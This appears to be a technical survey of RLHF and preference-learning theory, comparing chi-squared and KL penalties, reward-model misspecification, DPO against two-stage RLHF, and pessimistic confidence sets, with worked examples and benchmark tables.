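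χPO's regret bound has the same three terms as above, with a statistical error of order 1/√n in place of ε₂. Tuning β to the comparator gives √(C^π/n), and a β proportional to 1/√n, chosen without knowing the coverage, gives C^π/√n. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal regularized policy, so it does not cover a misspecified reward class. (Private and corruption-robust versions of χPO deal with altered labels.)

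The theorem also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If cycles are allowed, the natural target is the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the density ratio of such a policy is at most 2, yet every algorithm fails on at least one of them at every sample size, in the sense that some rival policy beats the learned one at least 53% of the time on average. The data must therefore cover the comparator's potential opponents as well as the comparator itself.

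### Why a KL penalty is weaker

With a KL penalty, the bracket in step 2 becomes ε₂√C^π̂ − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref), and the penalty can grow more slowly than the error. If a policy always gives a response with reference probability p, its KL divergence is log(1/p). In the earlier case with p = 1/10,000 and ε₂ = 0.01, where the reward error can be 1, the divergence is 9.2, so the penalty offsets the error only if β is at least 0.11. A chi-squared penalty offsets it with β = 0.0002. A KL penalty with β = 0.11 also limits how far the policy can move on common responses, where the reward model may be accurate.

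The optimal KL policy has exponential weights, so its density ratio to π_ref can be close to exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 485 million, compared with at most 21 under the chi-squared penalty. Drawing one sample from the KL policy by rejection sampling from π_ref could take a comparable number of draws.

In Huang and colleagues' example with one common and two rare responses, r̂ may favor the bad rare one. Suppose it does, with n = 1,000 comparisons and β = 1/√n, or about 0.03. The KL policy then gives the bad response more than 99.9% of the time and has regret of almost ½ against the common one. With the same r̂ and β, the chi-squared policy gives the bad response 0.9% of the time, and its regret is about 0.004. The example also reproduces a pattern practitioners have observed in DPO, where training lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.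 Here the probability moves to a response that isn't in the dataset.

A larger β would solve the problem in this example, since the KL policy's regret is only about 0.03 at β = 0.145. To rule out this fix, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which one response is better than the rest by an amount of order 1/log n. Any β large enough to keep regret low on the original prompt is then too large to pick out the better response on the new one. With at least a constant probability, the KL policy's regret is at least of order 1/log n for every β, whereas χPO achieves 1/√n. Quadrupling the data halves 1/√n, but halving 1/log n requires squaring the sample size. In this construction ε₂ is of order 1/√n, so the regret under a KL penalty falls only as 1/log(1/ε₂), much more slowly than Best-of-N's ε₂^(2/3). The same lower bound applies to DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss, which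 several other papers had proposed as a remedy.

Huang and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
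| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard DPO setting, in the first row, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. It widens with more training and becomes very large when β is small, as the theory predicts. χPO's win rate can also fall with more training, dropping by 8 points between two and four passes at β = 0.05. The comparison uses the same β for both methods, although the same β imposes a much stronger penalty under χPO.

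### Heavy-tailed reward errors

KL penalties can also fail when rewards have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They study proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed under π_ref, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, for any target average proxy reward, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost no utility, because a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in the average of a light-tailed quantity. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

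When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward substantially with little KL divergence by producing extreme rewards very rarely. Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds any t ≥ 1 with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises the probability of exceeding one million from 10^(−18) to 10^(−5) adds about 15 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the reward had an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 12. The chi-squared penalty is large for the heavy-tailed policy, because its coverage coefficient is about 100 million.

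The results are more encouraging if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. They also note that only some high-scoring policies are catastrophic, so training may not find one.

They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did the Pythia model's scores on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so much divergence.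 These are small models from 2024, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Bounding it does not fix the KL penalty in general, because the penalty still fails in Huang and colleagues' example, where all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Inference-time experiments and adaptive penalties

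Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), the math and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and competition problems (MATH). With the weakest reward model, OASST, the accuracy of Best-of-N on GSM8K rose and then fell as N increased, while r̂ kept rising. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and stayed up. The next table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models, with InferenceTimePessimism first and Best-of-N second in each cell.

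| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism beats Best-of-N in eight of the twelve cells, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. They suspect the gaps are small because the answers are either right or wrong, in which case C^π and C∞ coincide and Best-of-N should do well. They expect a larger gap for finer measures of quality, such as whether the whole proof is correct.

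Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right penalty depends on the prompt. When high scores are rare, they favor a KL penalty, because its exponential weights are better at picking out the high-scoring responses. When many responses score near the maximum, they favor a chi-squared penalty, because its linear weights limit the damage from reward errors. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but this has nothing to do with the unbounded errors of Kwa and colleagues. In the paper's approximate regret bound for this case, the leading distortion term at β = 0.1 is 121 times as large for exponential weights as for linear ones. The argument compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that either penalty is better on a given prompt.

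The Best-of-Tails algorithm uses a family of penalties with an exponent that runs from 1 (KL) to 2 (chi-squared). For each prompt, it applies the Hill estimator to the top √N scores to estimate how crowded the region near the maximum is. If h is this estimate and h₀ is its median over all prompts, the exponent is 1 + h/(h + h₀), so a prompt with the median estimate gets 1.5. The formula is a heuristic, and the estimate can be noisy when N is below 50.

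Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with Best-of-N, a softened Best-of-N with exponential weights, and InferenceTimePessimism. They used the same three benchmarks and reward models from the same four families, with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B as reference policies and N up to 1,024. A fourth test used 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, a Pythia-1.4B policy, and a separate reward model as the true reward. Both versions of Best-of-N tended to lose true reward at large N, while InferenceTimePessimism leveled off early. Best-of-Tails beat all three on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM. It roughly matched Best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM, and it roughly matched InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM. Hsu and colleagues present these results as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

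Some of the early leveling off may occur because their formula makes the chi-squared policy weights proportional to 1 + r̂/β, without the shift λ from the exact solution. In the toy case, such a policy could never give the excellent answer more than 29% of the time, however small β is. The exact chi-squared policy always gives it once β is 0.1 or less.

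## Fitting preferences with a reward class that misses the true reward

The bounds so far take the reward model and its error as given. In offline RLHF, the reward model is fit to preference labels by maximum likelihood, so its error depends on both the reward class and which pairs of responses people compared.

### What maximum likelihood converges to

Let p⋆(y, y′) be the true probability that y beats y′, and let p_r(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) be the probability under a candidate reward function r. Let w(y, y′) be the share of the dataset's comparisons that pit y against y′. As n grows, the average log-likelihood of r approaches

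Σ w(y, y′) × [p⋆ log p_r + (1 − p⋆) log(1 − p_r)].

Each bracket is largest when p_r = p⋆, and it falls short of that maximum by exactly the KL divergence between the two win probabilities. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the member of the reward class that minimizes

Σ w(y, y′) × KL(p⋆ ‖ p_r).

If the class contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the fit recovers r⋆ up to a shift. The weights w then don't matter, provided the comparisons link all the responses. If the class is misspecified, no function in it matches every win rate, and the weights determine which mismatches count most. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves the same result for DPO, where the candidates are the implicit rewards of the policies the model can represent.

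The divergence compares win rates instead of rewards. An error of 1 in the reward gap gives a divergence of 0.12 when the two responses are equally good, but only 0.0025 when the true gap is 5 and the fitted gap is 6. So the limit generally has neither the smallest ε₂ nor the smallest ε∞ in the class.

The toy case with the feature "long" shows how much the weights matter. The fit depends only on how often the plain answer (reward 1) beats the long ones, which are vague (0) or excellent (2). When π_ref generates the pairs, 20% of the plain answer's long opponents are excellent. Suppose a data collector changes this share, and labels are clean and unlimited. The last two columns give the true expected reward after KL-regularized optimization. The reference policy's true expected reward is 0.70.

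| Excellent answers among the long opponents | Win rate of the plain answer | Fitted reward, short minus long | True reward, β = 1 | True reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 36% | −0.57 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Here, collecting more comparisons that include the best response makes the final policy worse than the reference policy. The fitted reward favors long answers, so the policy produces more of them, and four out of five long answers are vague.

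The limit can also be far from r⋆ when another function in the class is close to it everywhere. Suppose two common responses have true rewards 0.45 and 0.5, and a third response, with reference probability 1 in 1,000, has reward 0. The class contains a constant plus any multiple of one feature φ, which equals 0, 0.1 and 1 on the three responses. The function 0.5 − 0.5φ is within 0.05 of the true reward on every response. But nearly all informative comparisons are between the two common responses, and the one with the higher φ wins slightly more often. Maximum likelihood therefore gives φ a positive weight of about 0.24, which makes the fitted reward highest for the rare, worthless response. A policy that maximizes this reward has regret 0.5, ten times the best pointwise error in the class. (Random label flips can cause similar trouble even when the class contains r⋆, because the flipped win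 rates no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula.)

### Errors that depend only on the prompt

Some misspecification is harmless. Suppose r⋆(x, y) = f⋆(x, y) + b⋆(x) with f⋆ in the class, a condition that Lee and colleagues call weak realizability. A preference fit then converges to f⋆, because b⋆ depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

Their data are numerical rewards, such as ratings or verifier scores, not preference labels. The learner can therefore fit the rewards (pointwise regression) or the differences between rewards for the same prompt (pairwise regression). The differences don't contain b⋆.

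In one instance from the paper, pointwise regression picks the wrong response however much data it has. There are two equally common prompts and two responses, A and B, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The table gives each response's true reward and, in brackets, how often it appears in the data for that prompt.

| Response | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 (25%) | 0.125 (75%) | 0.3125 |
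| B | 0.75 (75%) | 0 (25%) | 0.5625 |

Response A is better than response B by 0.125 on both prompts, but A appears mostly on the prompt where all rewards are low, so its average observed reward is lower than B's (Simpson's paradox). The reward class has two functions, and both ignore the prompt. One is f⋆, which gives A 0.125 and B 0, and the other gives each response its average observed reward. The second has the smaller mean squared error (0.105 against 0.281), so pointwise regression selects it and the greedy policy always answers B. With 100 sampled prompts, the chance of avoiding this mistake is below 0.02%. Pairwise regression selects f⋆ as soon as one sampled prompt comes with both responses.

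For finite classes, Lee and colleagues bound the error of both methods. Let the data contain n_x prompts with n_a responses each, n = n_x·n_a in total. Let v be the variance of the reward noise, R_max the largest possible reward, F the largest value of any function in the class, and K the number of functions. Let s² be the smallest mean squared error in the class without any shift. Up to constants in the brackets, with high probability,

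pointwise: ε₂² ≤ 2s² + [(F² + F·R_max)/n_x + v/n] × log K,

pairwise: ε₂² ≤ [F²/n_x + (F·R_max + v)/n] × log K,

where ε₂ is the average reward error after the best shift for each prompt. Besides lacking the constant term 2s², the pairwise bound divides the F·R_max term by the total number of responses instead of the number of prompts, which helps when prompts differ widely in their baseline reward.

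As in the earlier sections, the effect of these errors on regret depends on coverage. A pessimistic policy has regret of at most 2ε₂√(C^π − 1) against the optimal policy π. The bound for the greedy policy replaces C^π with the largest coverage coefficient among the policies that the class could favor.

With linear rewards, pairwise regression isn't always better than pointwise regression. Suppose the true reward is θφ for a single prompt, and φ equals 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest. Every observed reward gives information about θ, but two random responses differ in φ only 2% of the time, so the other 98% of pairs contain only noise. Lee and colleagues' bounds reflect this. Pairwise regression avoids all the terms caused by b⋆, but one of its lower-order terms depends on how extreme the feature differences can be relative to their typical size. The corresponding pointwise term depends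 on the features themselves, and either term can be arbitrarily larger than the other.

The experiments show the same tradeoff. In a synthetic problem with 200 prompts and eight responses each, pointwise regression had lower regret than pairwise regression in every run when b⋆ was zero and informative pairs existed. When such pairs were rare, pairwise regression had lower regret once b⋆ was large enough. Lee and colleagues also trained linear scorers on frozen Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct representations, using 800 training prompts and true rewards from three existing reward models. Pairwise regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models once each prompt had at least 64 scored responses. At 512 responses, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

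RLHF gets the benefit of pairing automatically, since people compare responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the increase in estimation error from pairing also occurs with Bradley-Terry labels and the logistic loss.

Errors that depend on the response are another matter. Without weak realizability, the paper proves that for every learner there is a problem with expected regret of at least

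(1/48) × [√(C·s²) + R_max·√(C·log₂K/n)],

where C caps the coverage coefficient. On half of the prompts by probability, every function in the class rates two responses as equal. In truth, the rarer response, with reference probability 1/C, is better or worse by √(2C·s²), and the direction varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. Unlike the lower bound for a fixed reward model, this one applies to learners that see the original reward data and may output any policy. The construction hides the answer by spreading the error over a number of prompts that grows with n, so that no single prompt receives enough data. With a fixed set of prompts, a learner could eventually estimate each reward separately. The bound also depends on measuring error by an average. The pointwise error ε∞ in the construction is √(2C·s²), so relative to ε∞ there is no amplification.

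### Reward modeling against DPO

Two-stage RLHF has separate classes for the reward model and the policy, while DPO has only a policy class. Papers comparing the two methods under misspecification reach opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about which class is wrong.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, favor DPO. They assume Bradley-Terry labels and a true reward within ε∞ of some function that is linear in d_R features. Policies are log-linear, meaning that π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) with d_P features ψ. Regret is against the best policy, without the KL penalty. Up to constants and logarithms in the other terms, their bounds are

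RLHF: regret ≤ D + Λ_R·√(d_R/n) + 2ε∞,

DPO: regret ≤ D + Λ_P·d_P/(βn) + min{2ε∞, β·KL(π_θ‖π⋆)}.

D is the error from optimizing a KL-regularized objective when the goal is plain reward, and it shrinks as β does. Λ_R and Λ_P are large when the compared responses barely differ along some feature direction. π⋆ is the optimal regularized policy, and π_θ is its best log-linear approximation. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF keeps a constant error of 2ε∞, whereas DPO can avoid a constant error if β is set proportional to 1/√n and KL(π_θ‖π⋆) stays bounded.

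The result depends mostly on that condition. Substituting the closed form of π⋆ shows that β·KL(π‖π⋆) equals any policy π's shortfall from π⋆ on the regularized objective. If the policy class contains no good policy, this shortfall can't vanish as β shrinks, so the KL divergence must grow like 1/β. In the toy case with log-linear policies and the feature "long", KL(π_θ‖π⋆) is 8.4 at β = 0.1 and 98 at β = 0.01. Multiplying by β gives 0.84 and 0.98, which approach 1, the regret of always giving the plain answer. Tuning β also doesn't change the reward that DPO fits, because the log-linear implicit rewards form the same linear space for every β if θ is unbounded.

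If the policy features are rich enough for π_θ to equal π⋆, DPO avoids the error. But its implicit reward class then contains the true reward, so the advantage comes from a better class. The term 2ε∞ in both bounds has no coverage factor, and maximum likelihood can't guarantee such a bound in general. In the example with the rare, worthless response, the regret is 0.5, while 2ε∞ is 0.1.

Gopalan and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the policy class is too small. Their example has one prompt, three responses A, B and C with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a uniform reference policy. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't raise A's probability without lowering B's. Comparisons between A and C push θ up because A is better, while comparisons that involve B push it down. The fitted θ depends on the proportion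 of each kind, as the following values for β = 1 and unlimited clean data show.

| Method | Comparisons | θ | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO | each pair equally often | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| DPO | 90% A against C, 5% each of the others | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| RLHF with an unrestricted reward class | either of the above | −1.00 | 1.42 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO starts to favor A over B once about 65% of comparisons are between A and C. It then does worse than the reference policy it started from. Poor coverage doesn't explain this, since no policy here has a coverage coefficient above 3. Two-stage RLHF recovers the exact rewards from either dataset and then finds the best θ for them. It can't do worse than the reference policy, because that policy is in the policy class and has zero KL penalty.

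The example also suggests a fix. For large β, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B doesn't change the θ that RLHF would choose, because the two additions have canceling effects on θ. If the fit is free to choose this amount, it can match all three win rates, and how often each pair appears no longer matters. AuxDPO, a method by Gopalan and colleagues, adds auxiliary variables of this kind to the DPO loss. They report that it consistently beats DPO at matching held-out human preferences on language-model tasks.

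*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* covers both situations. It assumes infinite data and exact optimization, and measures performance by true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective both methods were designed for.

| | Reward class contains r⋆ | Reward class misses r⋆ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π⋆ | Both methods find π⋆ | DPO finds π⋆; RLHF can do worse |
| Policy class misses π⋆ | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse | Either can win |

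Nika and colleagues' case for DPO belongs in the top right cell, and Gopalan and colleagues' example in the bottom left. In the bottom right cell, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the reward class consists of exactly the policy class's implicit rewards, because both then fit the same reward and derive the same policy from it.

Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy as it trains, can beat both methods in that last case. The new comparisons change the weights w, so the fit improves on the responses the policy now produces. However, online DPO can't always match RLHF when only the policy class is misspecified. The paper gives an example in which online DPO reaches the same value as offline DPO, below that of RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble the true one.

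It is less clear which cell describes real language models. The paper argues that, at a given size, the policy's task is harder than the reward model's. A reward model only scores finished responses, but a policy must choose each token by the likely quality of its continuations, which depends on both the reward and the behavior of the reference model. Even without misspecification, this mixing can destroy useful structure. In a two-token example where only k of d reward features matter, a reward model's mean squared error can fall to about k·log d/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. But reward models are often much smaller than policies. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

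In the paper's experiments on a safety dataset with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 policy, RLHF did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, while online DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable and the reward model was weak. These results agree with the table, but the models are small and the experimenters chose which class to restrict, so the results don't show which kind of misspecification is more common in practice.

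## Pessimistic confidence sets when no reward in the class is right

Maximum likelihood can select a reward function that badly overrates a rare response, and a policy that maximizes it has high regret. Pessimism prevents this when the class contains the true reward, because every policy's worst-case score is then a lower bound on its true gain over π_ref. If no function in the class is right, the confidence set has to be wider, and the regret includes an error that widening doesn't reduce. The derivations and examples below were worked out for this report by modifying the proof of Zhan and colleagues, except where another source is named.

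### How wide the set must be

The usual confidence set contains every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the maximum. For a class of N functions, setting ζ = log(N/δ) keeps r⋆ in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. Because r⋆ generated the labels, the ratio of any fixed function's likelihood to r⋆'s has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. By a union bound, the probability that any function in the class has a log-likelihood more than log(N/δ) above r⋆'s is at most δ.

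This argument doesn't require r⋆ to be in the class. But if it isn't, the set has to keep r̄, the best approximation to r⋆ in the class, and r̄ fits the labels less well than r⋆ does. Let ε₂ and ε∞ be r̄'s average and pointwise errors. The expected shortfall in log-likelihood per comparison is the KL divergence between the true win probability and r̄'s, which is at most one eighth of the squared error in the reward gap. That squared error averages 2ε₂², so the expected shortfall over the dataset is at most nε₂²/4. By Bernstein's inequality, random variation adds at most nε₂² plus an amount that doesn't grow with n. A sufficient margin is therefore

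ζ = log(N/δ) + (5/4)nε₂² + a multiple of log(1/δ),

where the multiple depends on the range of the rewards. Per comparison, the widening is of order ε₂². With 1,000 functions, δ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.05, the usual margin is 9.9, and the misspecification term overtakes it at about 3,200 comparisons.

If the margin is too narrow, more data can make the policy worse. In the earlier example with a rare, worthless response, the class contains the functions c + wφ, and φ is largest on that response. The function with w = −0.5 is within 0.05 of the true reward everywhere, but maximum likelihood converges to w ≈ 0.24. With a fixed margin of 10, the confidence set on average excludes w = −0.5 after about 22,000 comparisons. After about 200,000, it contains only positive values of w. Every function in the set is then largest on the worthless response, so the pessimistic policy always gives that response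 and has regret 0.5. The widened set contains both positive and negative values of w at every sample size, so the pessimistic policy has the same average φ as π_ref and its regret is at most 0.073.

A margin that is too wide makes the policy too cautious. Suppose the set contains every reward function within average distance W of r⋆, after the best constant shift. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's worst-case gain over π_ref is its true gain minus W√(C^π − 1). In the toy case with the plain, vague and excellent answers, always giving the excellent one has a true gain of 1.3 and C^π = 10, so its worst-case gain is 1.3 − 3W, which is negative once W exceeds 0.43. When W reaches 0.64, the standard deviation of the true reward under π_ref, no policy has a positive worst-case gain and the learner can do no better than keep π_ref.

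Even the right margin admits functions that are less accurate than r̄, because labels reveal reward gaps only through the slope of σ, which can be as small as γ. With the widened margin, the argument of Zhan and colleagues bounds the average error of every function in the set by a constant times

(1/γ) × (√(log(N/δ)/n) + ε₂).

If reward gaps can be as large as 5, 1/γ is about 150, so the guarantee can be far weaker than ε₂ itself.

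### Five parts of the regret

The standard proof, as presented in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022), splits the regret into three parts. Only the gap between the comparator's true and pessimistic values can be positive.

Under misspecification, we can compare the pessimistic values with r̄ but not directly with r⋆, so the regret has five parts instead of three. Let G⋆(π) be the true gain of π over π_ref, Ḡ(π) the gain under r̄, and S(π) the smallest gain under any reward function in the confidence set. The policy π̂ maximizes S. For any comparator π, the regret J(π) − J(π̂) is the sum of these five parts.

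| Part | Expression | Size |
|---|---|---|
| r̄'s error on the comparator | G⋆(π) − Ḡ(π) | at most ε₂√(C^π − 1) |
| Width of the set | Ḡ(π) − S(π) | at most a multiple of (1/γ)(√(log(N/δ)/n) + ε₂)√(C^π − 1) |
| Optimization step | S(π) − S(π̂) | never positive |
| Pessimism step | S(π̂) − Ḡ(π̂) | never positive if the set contains r̄ |
| r̄'s error on the learned policy | Ḡ(π̂) − G⋆(π̂) | at most ε₂√(C^π̂ − 1), and at most 2ε∞ |

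Coverage of the comparator controls r̄'s error on the comparator and the width of the confidence set, but not r̄'s error on the learned policy π̂, which depends on where π̂ puts its probability. In the realizable case, r̄ = r⋆ and this error is zero.

If r̄ is accurate everywhere, its error on any policy the algorithm learns is at most 2ε∞. But the bound on the width still multiplies the approximation error by √(C^π − 1)/γ, so this proof doesn't rule out amplification even when ε∞ is small.

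The width measures a difference between two functions in the class, so for linear rewards we can replace √(C^π − 1) with √κ in that row. We can't do this for r̄'s error, because r̄ − r⋆ need not be linear in the features.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry for multi-step problems. The pessimistic value must be a lower bound on the true value of every policy, but it needs to be tight only for the comparator. Misspecification is harmful mainly because it breaks the lower bound, and the algorithm may then choose a policy whose true value is below its pessimistic value.

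### A class with one function

An example with one prompt and two responses shows how large r̄'s error on the learned policy can be. The common response has reference probability 0.9999 and true reward 0.5, and the rare one has reference probability 0.0001 and true reward 0. The class contains only r̄, which assigns the correct reward to the common response but a reward of 1 to the rare one.

The average error is ε₂ = √(0.0001 × 1²) = 0.01. The comparator always gives the common response, so C^π = 1.0001, which is almost perfect coverage. The confidence set is {r̄} for any margin and any dataset. The pessimistic policy therefore maximizes r̄ by always giving the rare response, and has regret 0.5.

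| Part | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| r̄'s error on the comparator | 0.0001 |
| Width of the set | 0 |
| Optimization step | −0.5 |
| Pessimism step | 0 |
| r̄'s error on the learned policy | 0.9999 |
| Regret | 0.5 |

The learned policy has C^π̂ = 10,000, and the bound ε₂√(C^π̂ − 1) is exact here. If the response is rarer, with a reference probability of 10^(−8), ε₂ falls to 0.0001 but the regret is still 0.5. So for this algorithm, no regret bound that depends only on ε₂ and the comparator's coverage can go to zero with ε₂.

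Adding r⋆ to the class would fix the problem as long as the confidence set kept both r⋆ and r̄. The two functions rank the rare and common responses in opposite orders, so pessimism would select π_ref, the only policy whose worst-case gain is not negative. Its regret is 0.00005. With r̄ alone, the worst case is always r̄, so pessimism has no effect.

A separate test of fit could catch the error in this example. A million comparisons would include about 200 between the two responses, and the rare one would win about 38% of them instead of the 62% that r̄ predicts. But the algorithm only compares the likelihoods of functions in the class with one another, so it can't detect that all of them fit badly.

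*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem for misspecified confidence sets. It studies numerical rewards in problems with many steps, where the class contains estimates of a policy's long-run reward. It also widens the set, by 39 times a squared approximation error, but it avoids the problem by requiring the approximation to be accurate on average under every policy the algorithm may choose, not only under the data distribution. In the one-function example, this squared error is 1, the squared mistake on the rare response, whereas ε₂² is 0.0001. The theorem still holds, but it gives no useful guarantee.

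Xie and colleagues also show that the regret bound grows only slightly when the comparator goes outside the data, if the functions in the set agree there. This result relies on the same assumption. In the one-function example, there is no disagreement about the rare response, but the only function is wrong about it.

### Considering rewards outside the class

Widening the set within the class can't help in this example, because no function in the class rates the rare response correctly. The learner could instead consider every reward function within average distance W of r̄, whether or not it belongs to the class. This set contains r⋆ if W is at least ε₂. By the same calculation as for the toy case, a policy's worst-case gain across the set is Ḡ(π) − W√(C^π − 1).

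Lee and colleagues' regret bound is for a pessimistic method that subtracts this penalty, with the fitted function in place of r̄. Their proof for the pessimistic policy requires only a valid bound W on the fitted function's average error, so it also covers errors that depend on the response, although the paper states the result under weak realizability.

A chi-squared penalty is a smoother version of the same idea. In the example, suppose the policy gives the rare response with probability q. With p = 0.0001, the penalized objective is

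0.5 + 0.5q − (β/2) × (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)),

which is largest at q = p + 0.5p(1 − p)/β, provided this is at most 1. For β = 0.01, q is about 0.0051 and the regret is about 0.0025, a 200-fold reduction from 0.5.

The two penalties behave differently when the learner underestimates the error. The next table gives the regret for several values of W and β when the true ε₂ is 0.01. As in the work of Lee and colleagues, the method with the square-root penalty chooses among policies that always give one response.

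| W or β | Regret, penalty W√(C^π − 1) | Regret, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.0063 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

Both terms of the square-root objective are linear in q once q exceeds p, so the method switches abruptly from one response to the other when W falls below about 0.005. The chi-squared penalty is quadratic, so its regret grows gradually. (Large values look harmless only because the comparator is so close to π_ref.)

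The confidence set protects against sampling error within the class. To also protect against errors that no function in the class can represent, we can subtract the chi-squared penalty from the confidence-set score S(π). As with a fixed reward model, the penalty then offsets r̄'s error on the learned policy. With β = ε₂/√(C^π − 1), that error and the optimization step together add at most ε₂√(C^π − 1), so the bound no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage. The other parts keep their bounds from the first table, and the pessimism step still drops out.

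### Knowing the error in advance

The margin ζ, the distance W and the best β all depend on ε₂, which a learner usually doesn't know. Lee and colleagues raise this problem for their own method. For pointwise regression, W² has to include twice the smallest mean squared error in the class, so the learner needs an upper bound on that error in advance. They mention a worst-case bound of 2F² + 2R_max², where F and R_max are the largest sizes of the fitted and true rewards, but warn that it can be much too large. With F = R_max = 1, it makes W at least 2.8. The regret guarantee 2W√(C^π − 1) is then below 1 only if C^π is below about 1.03, that is, only for comparators very close to π_ref.

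The same requirement appears in other forms. In the linear analysis of Zhou and colleagues, the pessimistic algorithm takes the radius of its confidence set as an input. The greedy algorithm doesn't need a radius, but its guarantee depends on estimating the reward weights accurately in every direction. Latham and Moharrami note that their guarantee for the learned policy can extend to other bounded reward models, but the extension requires a uniform error bound that includes approximation error. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version of their algorithm that replaces the margin with a weight on the log-likelihood. A small weight acts much like a wide confidence set, so the weight still has to be tuned. Xie and colleagues say that algorithms of this type commonly need to know the approximation error. They suggest that model selection might help but leave the question to future work.

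Research on corrupted rewards gives reason to doubt that full adaptation is possible. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an adversary alter a fraction α of a dataset with numerical rewards. They prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can both have vanishing regret on all clean datasets and be robust to corruption. This holds even if the algorithm is given the value α would take under corruption, without being given whether any corruption took place.

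The proof uses two actions. The first makes up a fraction α of the data and has an observed average reward of 1, and the second has an observed average of ½. If the data are clean, the first action is better. But its true reward could be 0 if an adversary changed all of its rewards to 1. An algorithm that succeeds on all clean datasets has to choose the first action, so it loses ½ in the corrupted case. An algorithm that guards against corruption may have to give up the better action when the data are clean.

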